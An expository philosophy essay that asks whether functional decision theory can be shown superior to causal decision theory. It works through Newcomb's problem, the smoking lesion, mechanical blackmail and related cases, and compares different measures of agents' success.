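# Can functional decision theory be shown better than causal decision theory without assuming that theories should be judged by how their followers fare?

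## Newcomb's problem and three theories of rational choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when she is unsure what will result. Decision theorists mostly agree that she should take the option with the highest expected utility, which is roughly the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probability. They disagree about how she should work out those probabilities. According to causal decision theory (CDT), the rational act is the one with the best expected causal consequences. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), it is the one that would be the best news if she learned she had performed it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), according to which an agent should choose as if she were selecting the output of her decision function wherever anything runs or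 models that function.

FDT's proponents argue mainly that agents who follow it end up with more utility than agents who follow CDT. A causal theorist can agree that they do and still deny that this bears on which act is rational, because she judges an act by what it causes in the situation at hand. Understanding her view requires a case where the theories recommend different acts, and a few concepts for stating the theories.

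### Expected utility

A decision problem consists of the acts open to an agent, the states the world might be in for all she knows, and the outcome of each act in each state. Her utilities are numbers that measure how much she wants each outcome, and her probabilities measure how confident she is in each state. In the cases below, utility is measured in dollars, so a second million is worth as much to her as the first.

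The states need to be chosen with care. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Whether she is going to pass or fail, studying only means she has less fun, so not studying looks better either way. Philosophers say that one act *dominates* another when it is never worse and sometimes better, and by the student's reasoning, not studying dominates studying.

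This is terrible advice, because studying changes her chance of passing. Schwarz fixes this by letting the probabilities depend on the act. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. He puts her utilities at 1 for passing without fun, −8 for failing without fun, 5 for passing with fun and −2 for failing with fun. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

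So the weight on a state has to be its probability *if* the agent performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* starts from a general formula of this kind, which in slightly different notation is:

EU(a) = Σ P(s if a) × u(a, s)

Here a is an act, s is a state, u(a, s) is the utility of doing a in s, and the sum is over all states. How one reads the "if" hardly matters for the student, because studying both helps to cause a pass and is evidence of one, but it matters a great deal in Newcomb's problem.

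### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares' version, an agent faces two boxes, a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right in 99% of similar cases has already forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in box B if the forecast was one-boxing and left the box empty if it was two-boxing. The predictor has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

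| | Box B full (forecast: one box) | Box B empty (forecast: two boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it pays $1,000 more in each column. Idleness also dominated in the student's table, but the dominance argument failed there. Whether it fails here too depends on whether the columns are independent of the act in the relevant sense, and the theories disagree about what that sense is.

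### Three formulas

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, set the theories out in parallel. In simplified notation, an agent should choose the act a that maximises:

- EDT: Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)
- CDT: Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) × u(a, s)
- FDT: Σ P(s | do(F = a)) × u(a, s)

All three lines use the same utilities, so the parties to this dispute value money equally, and all three include the same instruction to maximise. The lines differ only in the probability of a state on the supposition of an act.

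P(s | a) is ordinary conditional probability, the probability that s and a are both true divided by the probability that a is true. The agent adds "I do a" to her beliefs and revises the rest using every correlation she believes in.

The *do* in the other two lines comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, where a diagram with arrows from causes to effects represents the agent's beliefs. To work out do(Act = a), she sets her act to a, follows the arrows forward to revise the probabilities of its effects, and leaves all other probabilities unchanged. Other formulations of CDT, some of which use "if I were to do this, that would happen" conditionals instead of diagrams, give the same answer to Newcomb's problem.

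FDT applies the same operation to F, the output of the agent's decision function, which is the rule that takes her beliefs and goals and yields an act. She supposes that F = a and revises whatever depends on F. That includes her own bodily movement and, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, a good forecast of that movement.

### What each theory recommends

**EDT.** One-boxing is strong evidence that box B is full, and two-boxing is strong evidence that it is empty. The evidential theorist therefore compares:

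- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box, and she would do so even with a much less reliable predictor. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, calculated how reliable the agent must think the predictor is for this reasoning to favour taking one box. With these payoffs, she must think it is more than 50.05% reliable. The puzzle therefore doesn't require a nearly infallible predictor, since EDT and CDT disagree even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss.

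**CDT.** Nothing the agent does now can alter what is in box B. Let p be her probability that it is full. When she supposes one-boxing, p stays where it is, and it also stays there when she supposes two-boxing:

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing for every value of p. If she knows that she is a two-boxer and that the predictor is good, her p will be low, and she will expect to get about $1,000. This is unfortunate for her, but it gives her no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

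Schwarz gives an argument that shows the appeal of two-boxing. Suppose the agent has a friend who has seen inside box B and will signal which choice would get her more money. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent can therefore follow the advice without looking at the signal, or without having the friend. If she one-boxes, she acts against the advice she knows a fully informed friend would give her.

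A follower of **functional decision theory (FDT)** asks what would be true if the decision procedure they are using reached a different conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048, will both display 7336, though neither causes the other's display. Still, it would be odd to imagine one giving a different answer to that sum while the other's answer stayed the same. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of each *subjunctively depends* on that function.

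They count ordinary causal dependence as a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator displays would have written something else had the display been different. Coincidence doesn't qualify. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

On this view the predictor is like the second calculator. To forecast the agent well, the predictor must have some model of how she decides, and that model gives the same answer she does unless the predictor has made a mistake. So when the agent supposes that her function outputs "one box", she supposes that she takes one box and that the predictor very probably foresaw it. The probability that box B is full is then 0.99, compared with 0.01 when she supposes that the output is "two boxes". Her expected payoff is $990,000 from taking one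 box and $11,000 from taking two, so she takes one.

The functional theorist arrives at the same figures as EDT, but she doesn't treat her act as merely a sign that the box is full, and she doesn't believe that it sends a signal into the past. Before choosing, she may even be 99% sure that the box is full, since she knows what sort of agent she is. She still isn't tempted to take the extra thousand, because to suppose that she takes it, she must suppose that her function gives a different answer, and in that scenario the box is probably empty. This supposition is peculiar, since a function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact and could not have been otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory general account of how to reason from it.

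### Transparent boxes

In a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The agent sees the million in box B, and the question is whether she should still leave the thousand.

The answer depends on what the predictor forecasts. The predictor fills box B if and only if it forecasts that the agent would leave box A *upon seeing both boxes full*, which she may never see. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain why the forecast must be specified this way. Suppose the predictor simply forecast whether she would take one box. A contrary agent could resolve to take one box if the million is missing and two if it is there. She would then falsify every forecast, so no predictor could be reliable. Forecasting her response to full boxes avoids this problem, because that response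 doesn't depend on the forecast.

An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. This time an agent who follows EDT does the same, because her act can't be evidence about the contents of a box she is looking into.

The functional theorist takes only box B, although she can see the million in it and would lose nothing by taking the thousand as well. Her formula also differs from the others in how it treats what she sees. Causal and evidential theorists update on seeing the million, so they assign probability zero to box B being empty. The functional theorist asks what her function should output *given the input "both boxes full"*, and she evaluates that output without first ruling out the state in which she never receives the input. We can assume she would take both boxes if she found B empty. If her function's response to full boxes is to take one, she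 expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. If its response is to take both, she expects only 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one.

The verdict would change if the predictor decided whether to fill B by forecasting what the agent would do on seeing it *empty*. An agent who follows FDT would then take only B when she saw it empty, leaving the thousand, and take both boxes when she saw it full.

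### The smoking lesion

An agent is deciding whether to smoke. In her world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. 99% of people with the lesion get the cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She can't tell whether she has the lesion.

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist smokes, since abstaining wouldn't protect her from cancer. On the standard reading, an evidential theorist abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional theorist smokes. Her cancer doesn't depend on a model of how she decides, so her chance of getting it stays the same when she supposes a different output of her decision function. FDT is distinct from the other two theories because it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's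 problem but smoking here.

The case is a weak argument against EDT. Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which says that a person with the lesion would notice her craving (the "tickle"). Once she has taken the craving into account, they argue, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT permits it too. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers drop it in favour of other cases against EDT. It still illustrates more simply than those cases do which correlations FDT ignores.

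### The psychological twin

Two people in separate rooms must each cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. This is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, except that the two people are psychological twins who reason in the same way and know it.

A causal theorist defects, because her choice can't affect what happens in the other room and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. An evidential theorist cooperates, because her cooperating is excellent evidence that her twin cooperates. A functional theorist also cooperates. She and her twin are computing the same function, so she compares a world where it outputs "cooperate" in both rooms with one where it outputs "defect" in both.

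Lewis argued that this dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. Each is offered a thousand, and each gets a million if and only if the other turns down their own thousand. The twin's choice takes the place of the prediction, and it can come at the same time as the agent's choice or later, so long as the agent has no influence on it. Lewis concluded that the puzzle isn't confined to science fiction, since real people face prisoner's dilemmas against others who think much as they do.

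### Where the theories part

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Smoking lesion | Psychological twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | abstain | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | smoke | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | smoke | cooperate |

MacDermott and colleagues point out that FDT differs from CDT in two ways, either of which can be accepted without the other. First, the agent evaluates a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an act to every situation she might observe, without updating on what she has observed. Second, she counts logical dependence, like that between the two calculators, as well as physical causation. They describe a version of CDT that selects policies but considers only physical causes. An agent who follows it takes one box in both of Newcomb's problems, because her existing policy is among the causes of the forecast.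 She still defects against her twin, because her policy does not cause the twin's. So even a successful argument for one-boxing is not by itself an argument for FDT in particular.

The older dispute is about whether any argument for one-boxing succeeds. People are most often drawn to one-boxing because one-boxers make more money. Over many rounds against a 99% accurate predictor, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. Two-boxers accept this. Lewis grants that people who decline the thousand will probably get their millions and are justified in believing so, but he would still take the thousand, however reliable the predictor. The remaining question is whether the fact that one-boxers end up richer shows that one-boxing is rational.

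## Yudkowsky and Soares' argument and the measures of success it uses

Yudkowsky and Soares think that it does. They call their reasoning the argument from utility, and they use it to compare whole theories. In premises, it goes:

1. The better of two theories of rational choice is the one whose followers obtain more utility.
2. Followers of FDT obtain more utility than followers of CDT.
3. So FDT is a better theory of rational choice than CDT.

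They don't number the steps themselves. They restrict the claim about FDT's followers to agents with accurate beliefs about their situation and to *fair* problems, where the payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, not on which theory leads her to do it. With those restrictions, a causal theorist can concede the claim for Newcomb's problem and cases like it, but she rejects premise 1.

Other philosophers had defended versions of that premise, two of which Greene (2018) quotes in *Success-First Decision Theories*. Christopher Meacham wrote in 2010 that if we expect the users of one theory to be generally richer than the users of another, we have a prima facie reason to prefer the first. David Gauthier made a much stronger claim in 1986, that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other disposition.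 Yudkowsky and Soares need something closer to Gauthier's principle, because a causal theorist could accept Meacham's and say that other reasons outweigh the one it provides.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, states the parallel argument for EDT as an inference to the best explanation. EDT's followers are richer on average, the best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice, and so it probably does. This version doesn't assume at the outset that the theory with richer followers is the rational one. But a causal theorist might explain the wealth differently, by saying that one-boxers are rich because the predictor gave them a full box to choose from.

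The word "better" is also ambiguous, since it could mean more useful or correct. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from their argument that FDT is "a more useful and general theory of rational choice", and at the end of the paper they suggest that it may be the correct one. A causal theorist might well agree that FDT would be useful to anyone who expects to meet many predictors, but still think it wrong about which act is rational once the predictions have been made.

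### How much rests on it

The argument from utility is one of three that Yudkowsky and Soares give for taking only box B in the transparent-box problem. The second is that followers of CDT and EDT would commit in advance to taking one box if they could, so it should be rational to act as if they had. The third is that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, yet a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in box B.

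Yudkowsky and Soares don't treat these arguments as independent support. They say that the argument from utility gives the other two their "teeth", and that they would plausibly endorse binding or blindfolding oneself if that were important for getting utility. They write that "utility has primacy", and in their conclusion they describe their "primary case" for FDT as being that it does much better in various dilemmas.

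Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT case by case. FDT's followers do better than CDT's in Newcomb's problem, better than EDT's in the smoking lesion, and better than both in Parfit's hitchhiker. In the last problem, a driver finds the agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Nobody can make her pay once she is there, but the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Followers of CDT and EDT wouldn't pay once they were safe, so the driver usually leaves them to die. Death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, so their expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A follower of FDT would pay, so her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

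Yudkowsky and Soares rely on utility partly because they distrust the obvious alternative, dominance, which causal theorists cite in favour of two-boxing. They point out that each theory has its own rule about what to hold fixed when comparing two acts. If we hold fixed the link between the agent's decision function and the forecast, two-boxing no longer dominates. They conclude that dominance can't decide between the theories, and prefer to compare how much utility each theory tends to achieve in practice.

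In the most quoted statement of their argument, Yudkowsky and Soares say that proponents of all three theories can agree that it would be "great news" to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because people who follow it get more of what they want. They suggest it would then be strange if some other theory were correct. They imagine parents hiding decision theory textbooks from their children for fear that the children will learn the correct theory and do worse. The passage appears in the paper's revised version of May 2018, and the philosopher William MacAskill quotes it in full in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019).

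"News" is an odd word here, because Yudkowsky and Soares themselves criticise followers of EDT for managing the news, that is, for choosing acts that are signs of a good outcome but don't help bring it about. In the smoking lesion problem, a parent would be glad to hear that her daughter doesn't smoke, since that would suggest the daughter is healthy, but it wouldn't follow that the daughter is rational not to smoke. The passage therefore relies on the assumption that following FDT would get the daughter more of what she wants, and not merely be a sign that she will get it. One could repair the passage by asking which theory a parent should *teach* her daughter.

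MacAskill replies that even then the answer depends on what the parent knows. Suppose long-dead predictors have filled the daughter's boxes. He would hope that she followed EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was in them, but CDT if he had seen inside and she hadn't, because she would then take all the boxes. So the agreement that Yudkowsky and Soares expect would hold at most among parents who haven't seen inside the boxes.

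Soares and Levinstein put much less weight on this kind of argument, and their paper omits the daughter example. They rest their case mainly on problems where they think nearly everyone will agree about the right answer. They say Newcomb's problem can't be convincing evidence for either side because intuitions about it are so divided.

Yudkowsky and Soares define their measure of success rather loosely. They admit that they don't yet know whether FDT is optimal, "or even (on a formal level) what optimality consists in", and say they would like a general-purpose metric for comparing theories. The closest they come to a definition is near the start of the paper, where they take the utility an agent achieves to be what we would expect her to attain on average if she faced the dilemma repeatedly.

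This definition is less clear than it sounds. If the agent knew that she would meet the same predictor a hundred times, taking one box today might cause a more favorable forecast tomorrow, and a causal theorist would then have an ordinary reason to take one box. Wells avoids the problem by supposing that the agent always believes she is choosing only once and forgets each round before the next. The definition also leaves open whom to average over, which matters more.

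### Three ways to count

Greene suggests thinking of decision problems as experiments, like trials of a drug. An experimenter varies one thing, controls for others and records the utility that results. Decision theorists run their experiments in thought and work out the results from the description of the problem. Depending on what they vary and what they control for, they get different measures of success:

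- *Average by act*: put many people into the problem, sort them by what they did, and compare the average utility of each group. The experimenter does nothing to stop the forecast, or anything else, from varying along with the act.
- *Agent success*: give people different theories to follow, put them into the problem, and compare the average utility of each theory's followers.
- *Act success*: take an agent in a particular state, such as facing a full box, and compare what each of her acts would yield in that state.

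Each of these assumes that the agents' beliefs are accurate. Greene notes that Nozick originally specified only that *you* have enormous confidence in the predictor. We can't infer who gets rich unless we add that this confidence is justified.

Wells points out that the expected return on an act, in the sense of the average by act, is the same as its evidential expected value, so anyone who always chooses the act with the best average is following EDT. A defender of FDT therefore can't use this measure as her standard, since it would favour EDT whenever the two theories disagreed.

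In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000, so the average by act favours one-boxing by $979,000. Agent success gives the same result, because all followers of FDT take one box and all followers of CDT take two. Act success favours two-boxing by $1,000, whether box B is full or empty.

One-boxers find box B full 99% of the time and two-boxers find it full 1% of the time, a difference worth 0.98 × $1,000,000 = $980,000 on average. One-boxers also give up the other box's $1,000, so they end up $979,000 ahead. *Why one-box?*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, states the remaining disagreement plainly. Speaking for the two-boxer, its author grants that the one-boxing agent wins, but says that a decision should get credit only for the winnings it causes. By that rule, the decision to one-box loses $1,000, and the $980,000 is due to something else about the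 agent.

### The smoking lesion

We can't tell from Newcomb's problem whether Yudkowsky and Soares are averaging over acts or over theories, since both give the same results, but we can tell from the smoking lesion. In their model of the evidential agent's beliefs, every smoker has the lesion and no abstainer does, so the averages are the same as in Newcomb's problem, $11,000 for smokers and $990,000 for abstainers.

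So the average by act favours abstaining by $979,000, and would favour it even if the correlation were very weak. The lesion raises the chance of cancer by 98 percentage points, so each percentage point by which the lesion is more common among smokers than abstainers lowers the smokers' average by $9,800. A difference of just over a tenth of a percentage point would cancel out the $1,000 they get from smoking.

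Agent success depends on how common the lesion is among the followers of each theory. Suppose a random half of all people have it, whatever theory they follow. Everyone then has a 50% chance of cancer (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01). Followers of FDT and CDT smoke, and average $501,000. Followers of EDT, on the standard reading, abstain and average $500,000. This $1,000 difference would be the same if the lesion were rarer or more common. Smoking is also better by $1,000 in terms of act success, since an agent gains that much by smoking whether or not she has the lesion.

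Much here depends on the assumption that the lesion strikes people whatever theory they follow. Suppose instead that the lesion draws people towards theories that let them smoke, so that 60% of FDT's followers have it and only 40% of EDT's. FDT's followers would then average $403,000 and EDT's $598,000. This would be a poor reason to prefer EDT, because nobody could get rid of the lesion by switching to EDT.

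Greene explicitly assumes that the smoker believes her decision theory has no causal effect, at any point, on whether she has the lesion. If it did, he says, she would be facing a Newcomb problem and not a medical one.

Agent success, then, has to be measured by what following a theory causes people to get, as in a trial where the experimenter assigns treatments at random, and not by the average among people who happen to follow it. To stop the lesion from counting against FDT, its defenders must separate what a theory causes from what merely goes along with it. The causal theorist draws the same distinction for acts, so she can ask why it should matter for theories but not for acts. This question is not a problem for Greene, who thinks the two sides can agree that causes are what matter and differ only over whether to study the effects of acts or of decision theories. But then an appeal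 to agent success needs a further reason for studying theories.

Yudkowsky and Soares notice another oddity about the average by act. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. A follower of EDT can have accurate beliefs in this problem only if she lives among people who decide differently from her and doesn't know that they do.

Their formal version of the case shows how misleading this average can be. In it, the lesion changes what people want, so that those who have it value smoking at $1,000 and those who don't slightly dislike smoking. Among followers of FDT, those with the lesion smoke and average $11,000, while those without it abstain and average $990,000. The abstainers are far richer, though both groups follow the same theory and no smoker would gain by abstaining.

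Soares and Levinstein reject judging acts by the average payoff of the people who perform them in a similar case, which they take from the philosopher James Joyce. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Killing him is worth 10 units of utility, shooting and missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population has a lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and all who shoot miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and all who shoot hit. In a population of 1,000, there are 160 misses and 80 hits, so people who shoot average about −16.7. But if all 1,000 shot, the average would be +2.

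On one way of filling in the details, FDT recommends shooting. Soares and Levinstein accept that people who shoot may be worse off on average, and attribute this to factors outside the theory's control. A causal theorist says much the same about people who take both boxes. The two explanations differ only if the forecast depends on the agent's decision function and the lesion doesn't. This is FDT's central claim about dependence, and average outcomes can't establish it.

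### Mechanical blackmail

In the problems so far, agent success has agreed with at least one of the other measures. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a case, due to Soares and Benja Fallenstein, where it agrees with none of them.

A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it were published. She has written a program that, once started, sends the agent a letter and publishes the information after 24 hours unless the agent wires her $1,000. She can't stop the program herself. Since she doesn't want to lose $1,000,000, she starts it only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving the letter. The agent has received the letter and must decide whether to pay.

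Followers of CDT and EDT pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. A follower of FDT refuses, for the same reason she leaves the $1,000 behind in the transparent-box problem. If her function outputs "refuse" when she receives a letter, the blackmailer will probably never send one.

If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, someone who would refuse to pay never receives the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also consider a blackmailer who has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. They assume that people who would pay always get the letter. Payers then lose $1,000 each, and refusers lose 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. Refusing is therefore better by $100 on average when measured by agent success.

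The two policies break even at an error rate of 0.1%, where refusers also lose $1,000 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a follower of FDT would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but this must be a misprint. At that rate, refusing costs only $110 on average, so she would still refuse. They presumably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100. They make a similar slip in discussing Newcomb's problem, where they give the evidential agent's expected payoff from one-boxing as $999,000. It should be $990,000, the figure they give for the functional agent.

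Judged by act success, however, paying is better by $999,000, because once the letter has come, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. The average by act gives the same result, because only people who have received the letter can pay or refuse, and all who refuse lose the million.

If each theory had a million followers, the blackmailer would send letters to all of CDT's followers, who would pay and lose $1 billion in total. She would send only 900 letters to FDT's followers, who would refuse and lose $900 million. FDT's followers would do slightly better as a group, but each of the 900 would have saved $999,000 by paying. If this is to show that a recipient is rational to refuse, it must matter to her choice that the other 999,100 followers never got a letter.

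The table shows which act does better on each measure, and by how much.

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Mechanical blackmail (0.09% error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average by act | one box, by $979,000 | abstain, by $979,000 | pay, by $999,000 |
| Agent success | one box, by $979,000 | smoke, by $1,000 | refuse, by $100 |
| Act success | two boxes, by $1,000 | smoke, by $1,000 | pay, by $999,000 |

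Across these cases, the average by act matches EDT's recommendations, agent success matches FDT's, and act success matches CDT's. This is almost true by definition for EDT and CDT, but not for FDT, since another theory might recommend the same acts for different reasons.

### Which theory does better?

Schwarz similarly says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that it isn't clear whether FDT's followers do better than CDT's, because that depends on how one measures success. Someone who already faces a choice about whether to give in to blackmail does far better by following CDT. Someone who can see the million in a transparent box also does better by following CDT, but gains only the extra thousand. FDT's followers do better if one also counts the problems they avoid, since a blackmailer who recognises them will usually leave them alone.

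Schwarz accepts that it can make sense to count these effects. He compares this to an engineer asking how to build an agent that gets as much utility as possible over its lifetime. But even if the answer were to build one that follows FDT, he wouldn't be persuaded that refusing to pay is right once the agent has the letter.

A reader replied that if the predictor is perfect, the situations where CDT does better can never arise, and that if the predictor is imperfect, they are rarer than the situations where FDT does better. Schwarz answered that he had imperfect predictors in mind. He granted that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he didn't think this was the right test. He preferred to compare the theories across a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about", and he thought selfish followers of CDT generally do better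 on that test. He added that he couldn't prove his test was the better one.

The difference between 900 letters and a million counts against CDT only if we weight each problem by how often each kind of agent ends up in it, and weighting problems this way already measures agents' success. Schwarz's test omits the weighting, which favors CDT just as much as including it favors FDT, so neither test gives supporters of the other theory a reason to switch.

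### MacAskill's inventory

MacAskill agrees with something like the spirit of judging theories by the utility they achieve, but he complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle on what this means. He collects passages from their paper in which the standard is, variously:

- how much utility agents who follow the theory get, as in the passage about the daughter;
- how much they would get on average if they faced a dilemma repeatedly;
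- how much they get "in expectation", with no indication of when one should take the expectation;
- how much utility theories tend to achieve in practice;
- how well a theory does within the class of fair problems;
- how much the agent would receive in possible worlds other than her own.

Some of these measures may be equivalent, but not all of them are. In mechanical blackmail, an agent who calculates her expected loss before the blackmailer makes a prediction expects to lose $900 by refusing and $1,000 by paying. If she calculates it after the letter arrives, she expects to lose $1,000,000 by refusing. The claim that FDT's followers get more expected utility is therefore true before the prediction but badly false once the letter has arrived.

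Abram Demski, who defends theories of this family, responded in the comments that the vagueness was partly deliberate, since FDT was meant as an umbrella term. He proposed a more exact standard, expected utility according to the agent's prior, which would specify when to take the expectation. MacAskill finds it striking that the paper never mentions this standard.

In the formulation he finds most often, which is about agents, the best theory is the one that would produce the most utility over an agent's lifetime if she used it. He borrows some distinctions from moral philosophy to explain what troubles him about this.

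One distinction is between the things a theory can evaluate, which include acts, people's characters, motives and dispositions, and the rules they live by. A theory can also evaluate one of these in terms of another. Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, for example, judges sets of rules by their consequences but judges acts by whether they conform to the best set of rules. On Hooker's view, the right act on a given occasion may therefore not be the one with the best consequences.

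He also separates a *criterion of rightness*, the standard that makes an act right, from a *decision procedure*, the method someone uses to decide. A chess player wins by checkmating her opponent's king, but she would play badly if she thought about nothing else, so she relies on rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, act utilitarians say that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but many of them would advise people to keep their promises and be kind to their friends without calculating. Learning that utilitarianism is true might even make some people worse at doing what it says is right.

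MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as looking for the best decision procedure and then judging acts by whether they conform to it, much as Hooker judges acts by the best rules. CDT and EDT, by contrast, are criteria of rightness for acts. If that is right, FDT is "not playing the same game" as its supposed rivals, and comparing them side by side is strange. A causal theorist could agree that FDT is a better procedure to have, as a utilitarian can agree that it is better to be someone who doesn't calculate.

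Another problem with treating the search as one for the best procedure is that FDT would probably not win. MacAskill says that he doesn't run any of the three theories and is glad of it, because no human brain could do the calculations. He relies on rough heuristics almost all the time. Yudkowsky and Soares know that the calculations are intractable in real life, but they study idealised agents because they expect agents who only approximate the theories to have similar relative strengths and weaknesses. They may be right, but they don't argue for it, and it wouldn't show that an approximation to FDT does better than a set of heuristics based on none of the three.

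MacAskill's reading fits parts of the paper well. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that the best normative theory endorses. But his reading doesn't fit everything that FDT's defenders say. Soares and Levinstein state in a footnote that FDT, like CDT and EDT, tells the agent which actions to perform, not which algorithm to have. The agent considers different outputs of her algorithm only to work out what to do. And when Yudkowsky and Soares discuss someone holding a blackmail letter, they say that she should refuse, not merely that it is good to be the sort of person who refuses.

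If FDT makes claims about acts, it does compete with CDT, and the two theories contradict each other about what she should do with the letter. But the $100 advantage in agent success isn't enough to support FDT's answer. A causal theorist can accept the figure and agree that it is better to be an agent who refuses, while denying that refusing is the better act. The causal theorist could even evaluate agents and acts separately, each by its own causal effects, as MacAskill recommends. To rule this out, Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason why the success of a theory's followers should determine which of their acts are rational.

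## Why a causal theorist can reject agent success

A causal theorist doesn't need to wait for such a reason, because she can already explain why one-boxers are rich without crediting their choice. Causal theorists developed this explanation in the 1970s, when it was followers of EDT who cited one-boxers' wealth in support of their theory.

### The taunt and the reply

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis records the taunt that gave the argument its usual name: if two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich? One-boxers think two-boxers are poor because they irrationally chose not to have a million. Lewis answers that two-boxers never had that choice, because there was no million to take when they chose.

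Gibbard and Harper had already taken this view in "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility", a 1976 discussion paper published in 1978. They think an agent should judge each act by what would happen if he performed it. By that test, taking both boxes is better by $1,000. Their moral, which Lewis quotes, is that if a good predictor richly rewards the irrationality she foresees, irrational people will be rich. Lewis prefers "pre-rewarded", to avoid suggesting that the choice causes the reward.

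James Joyce retells the problem without boxes in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a passage Greene quotes. A psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you $1,000. He warns you that on Friday he deposited $1,000,000 in your account if he predicted you would refuse, and nothing if he predicted you would accept. Greene thinks this version makes it especially clear that refusing achieves nothing.

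Joyce then imagines that Irene, who refused, taunts Rachel, who accepted. Rachel replies that she isn't rich because she isn't the sort of person the psychologist expects to refuse, so $1,000 was the most she could have got. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel admits that she does, but says she envies the balance in Irene's account before the offer. She still thinks Irene should have taken the $1,000.

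Lewis, Gibbard and Harper, and Joyce all make much the same argument. The predictor put more money in front of the one-boxer than in front of the two-boxer, and neither could change that when they chose. A fair comparison of their choices therefore holds the money on offer fixed, and taking both boxes then always yields $1,000 more.

In *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, Gallow considers a predictor who is right 90% of the time. One-boxers have an average of $901,000 in front of them and take $900,000 of it. Two-boxers have an average of $101,000 in front of them and take all of it. So when the one-boxer asks the two-boxer why she isn't rich, the two-boxer can ask why the one-boxer lost so much money.

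The causal theorist grants that one-boxers are richer in Newcomb's problem but denies that they chose better. She needn't grant that they are richer in general. Schwarz points out that a disposition to take one box may also affect outcomes in other situations, and nothing guarantees that it makes them richer there.

Wells supports the reply with a case he calls Bluecomb. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue has blue eyes, always takes one box, and usually gets $1,000,000. Green has green eyes, always takes both boxes, and usually gets $1,000. Blue ends up much richer, but he gives up $1,000 every time, and nobody would take his wealth as a sign that he chose well.

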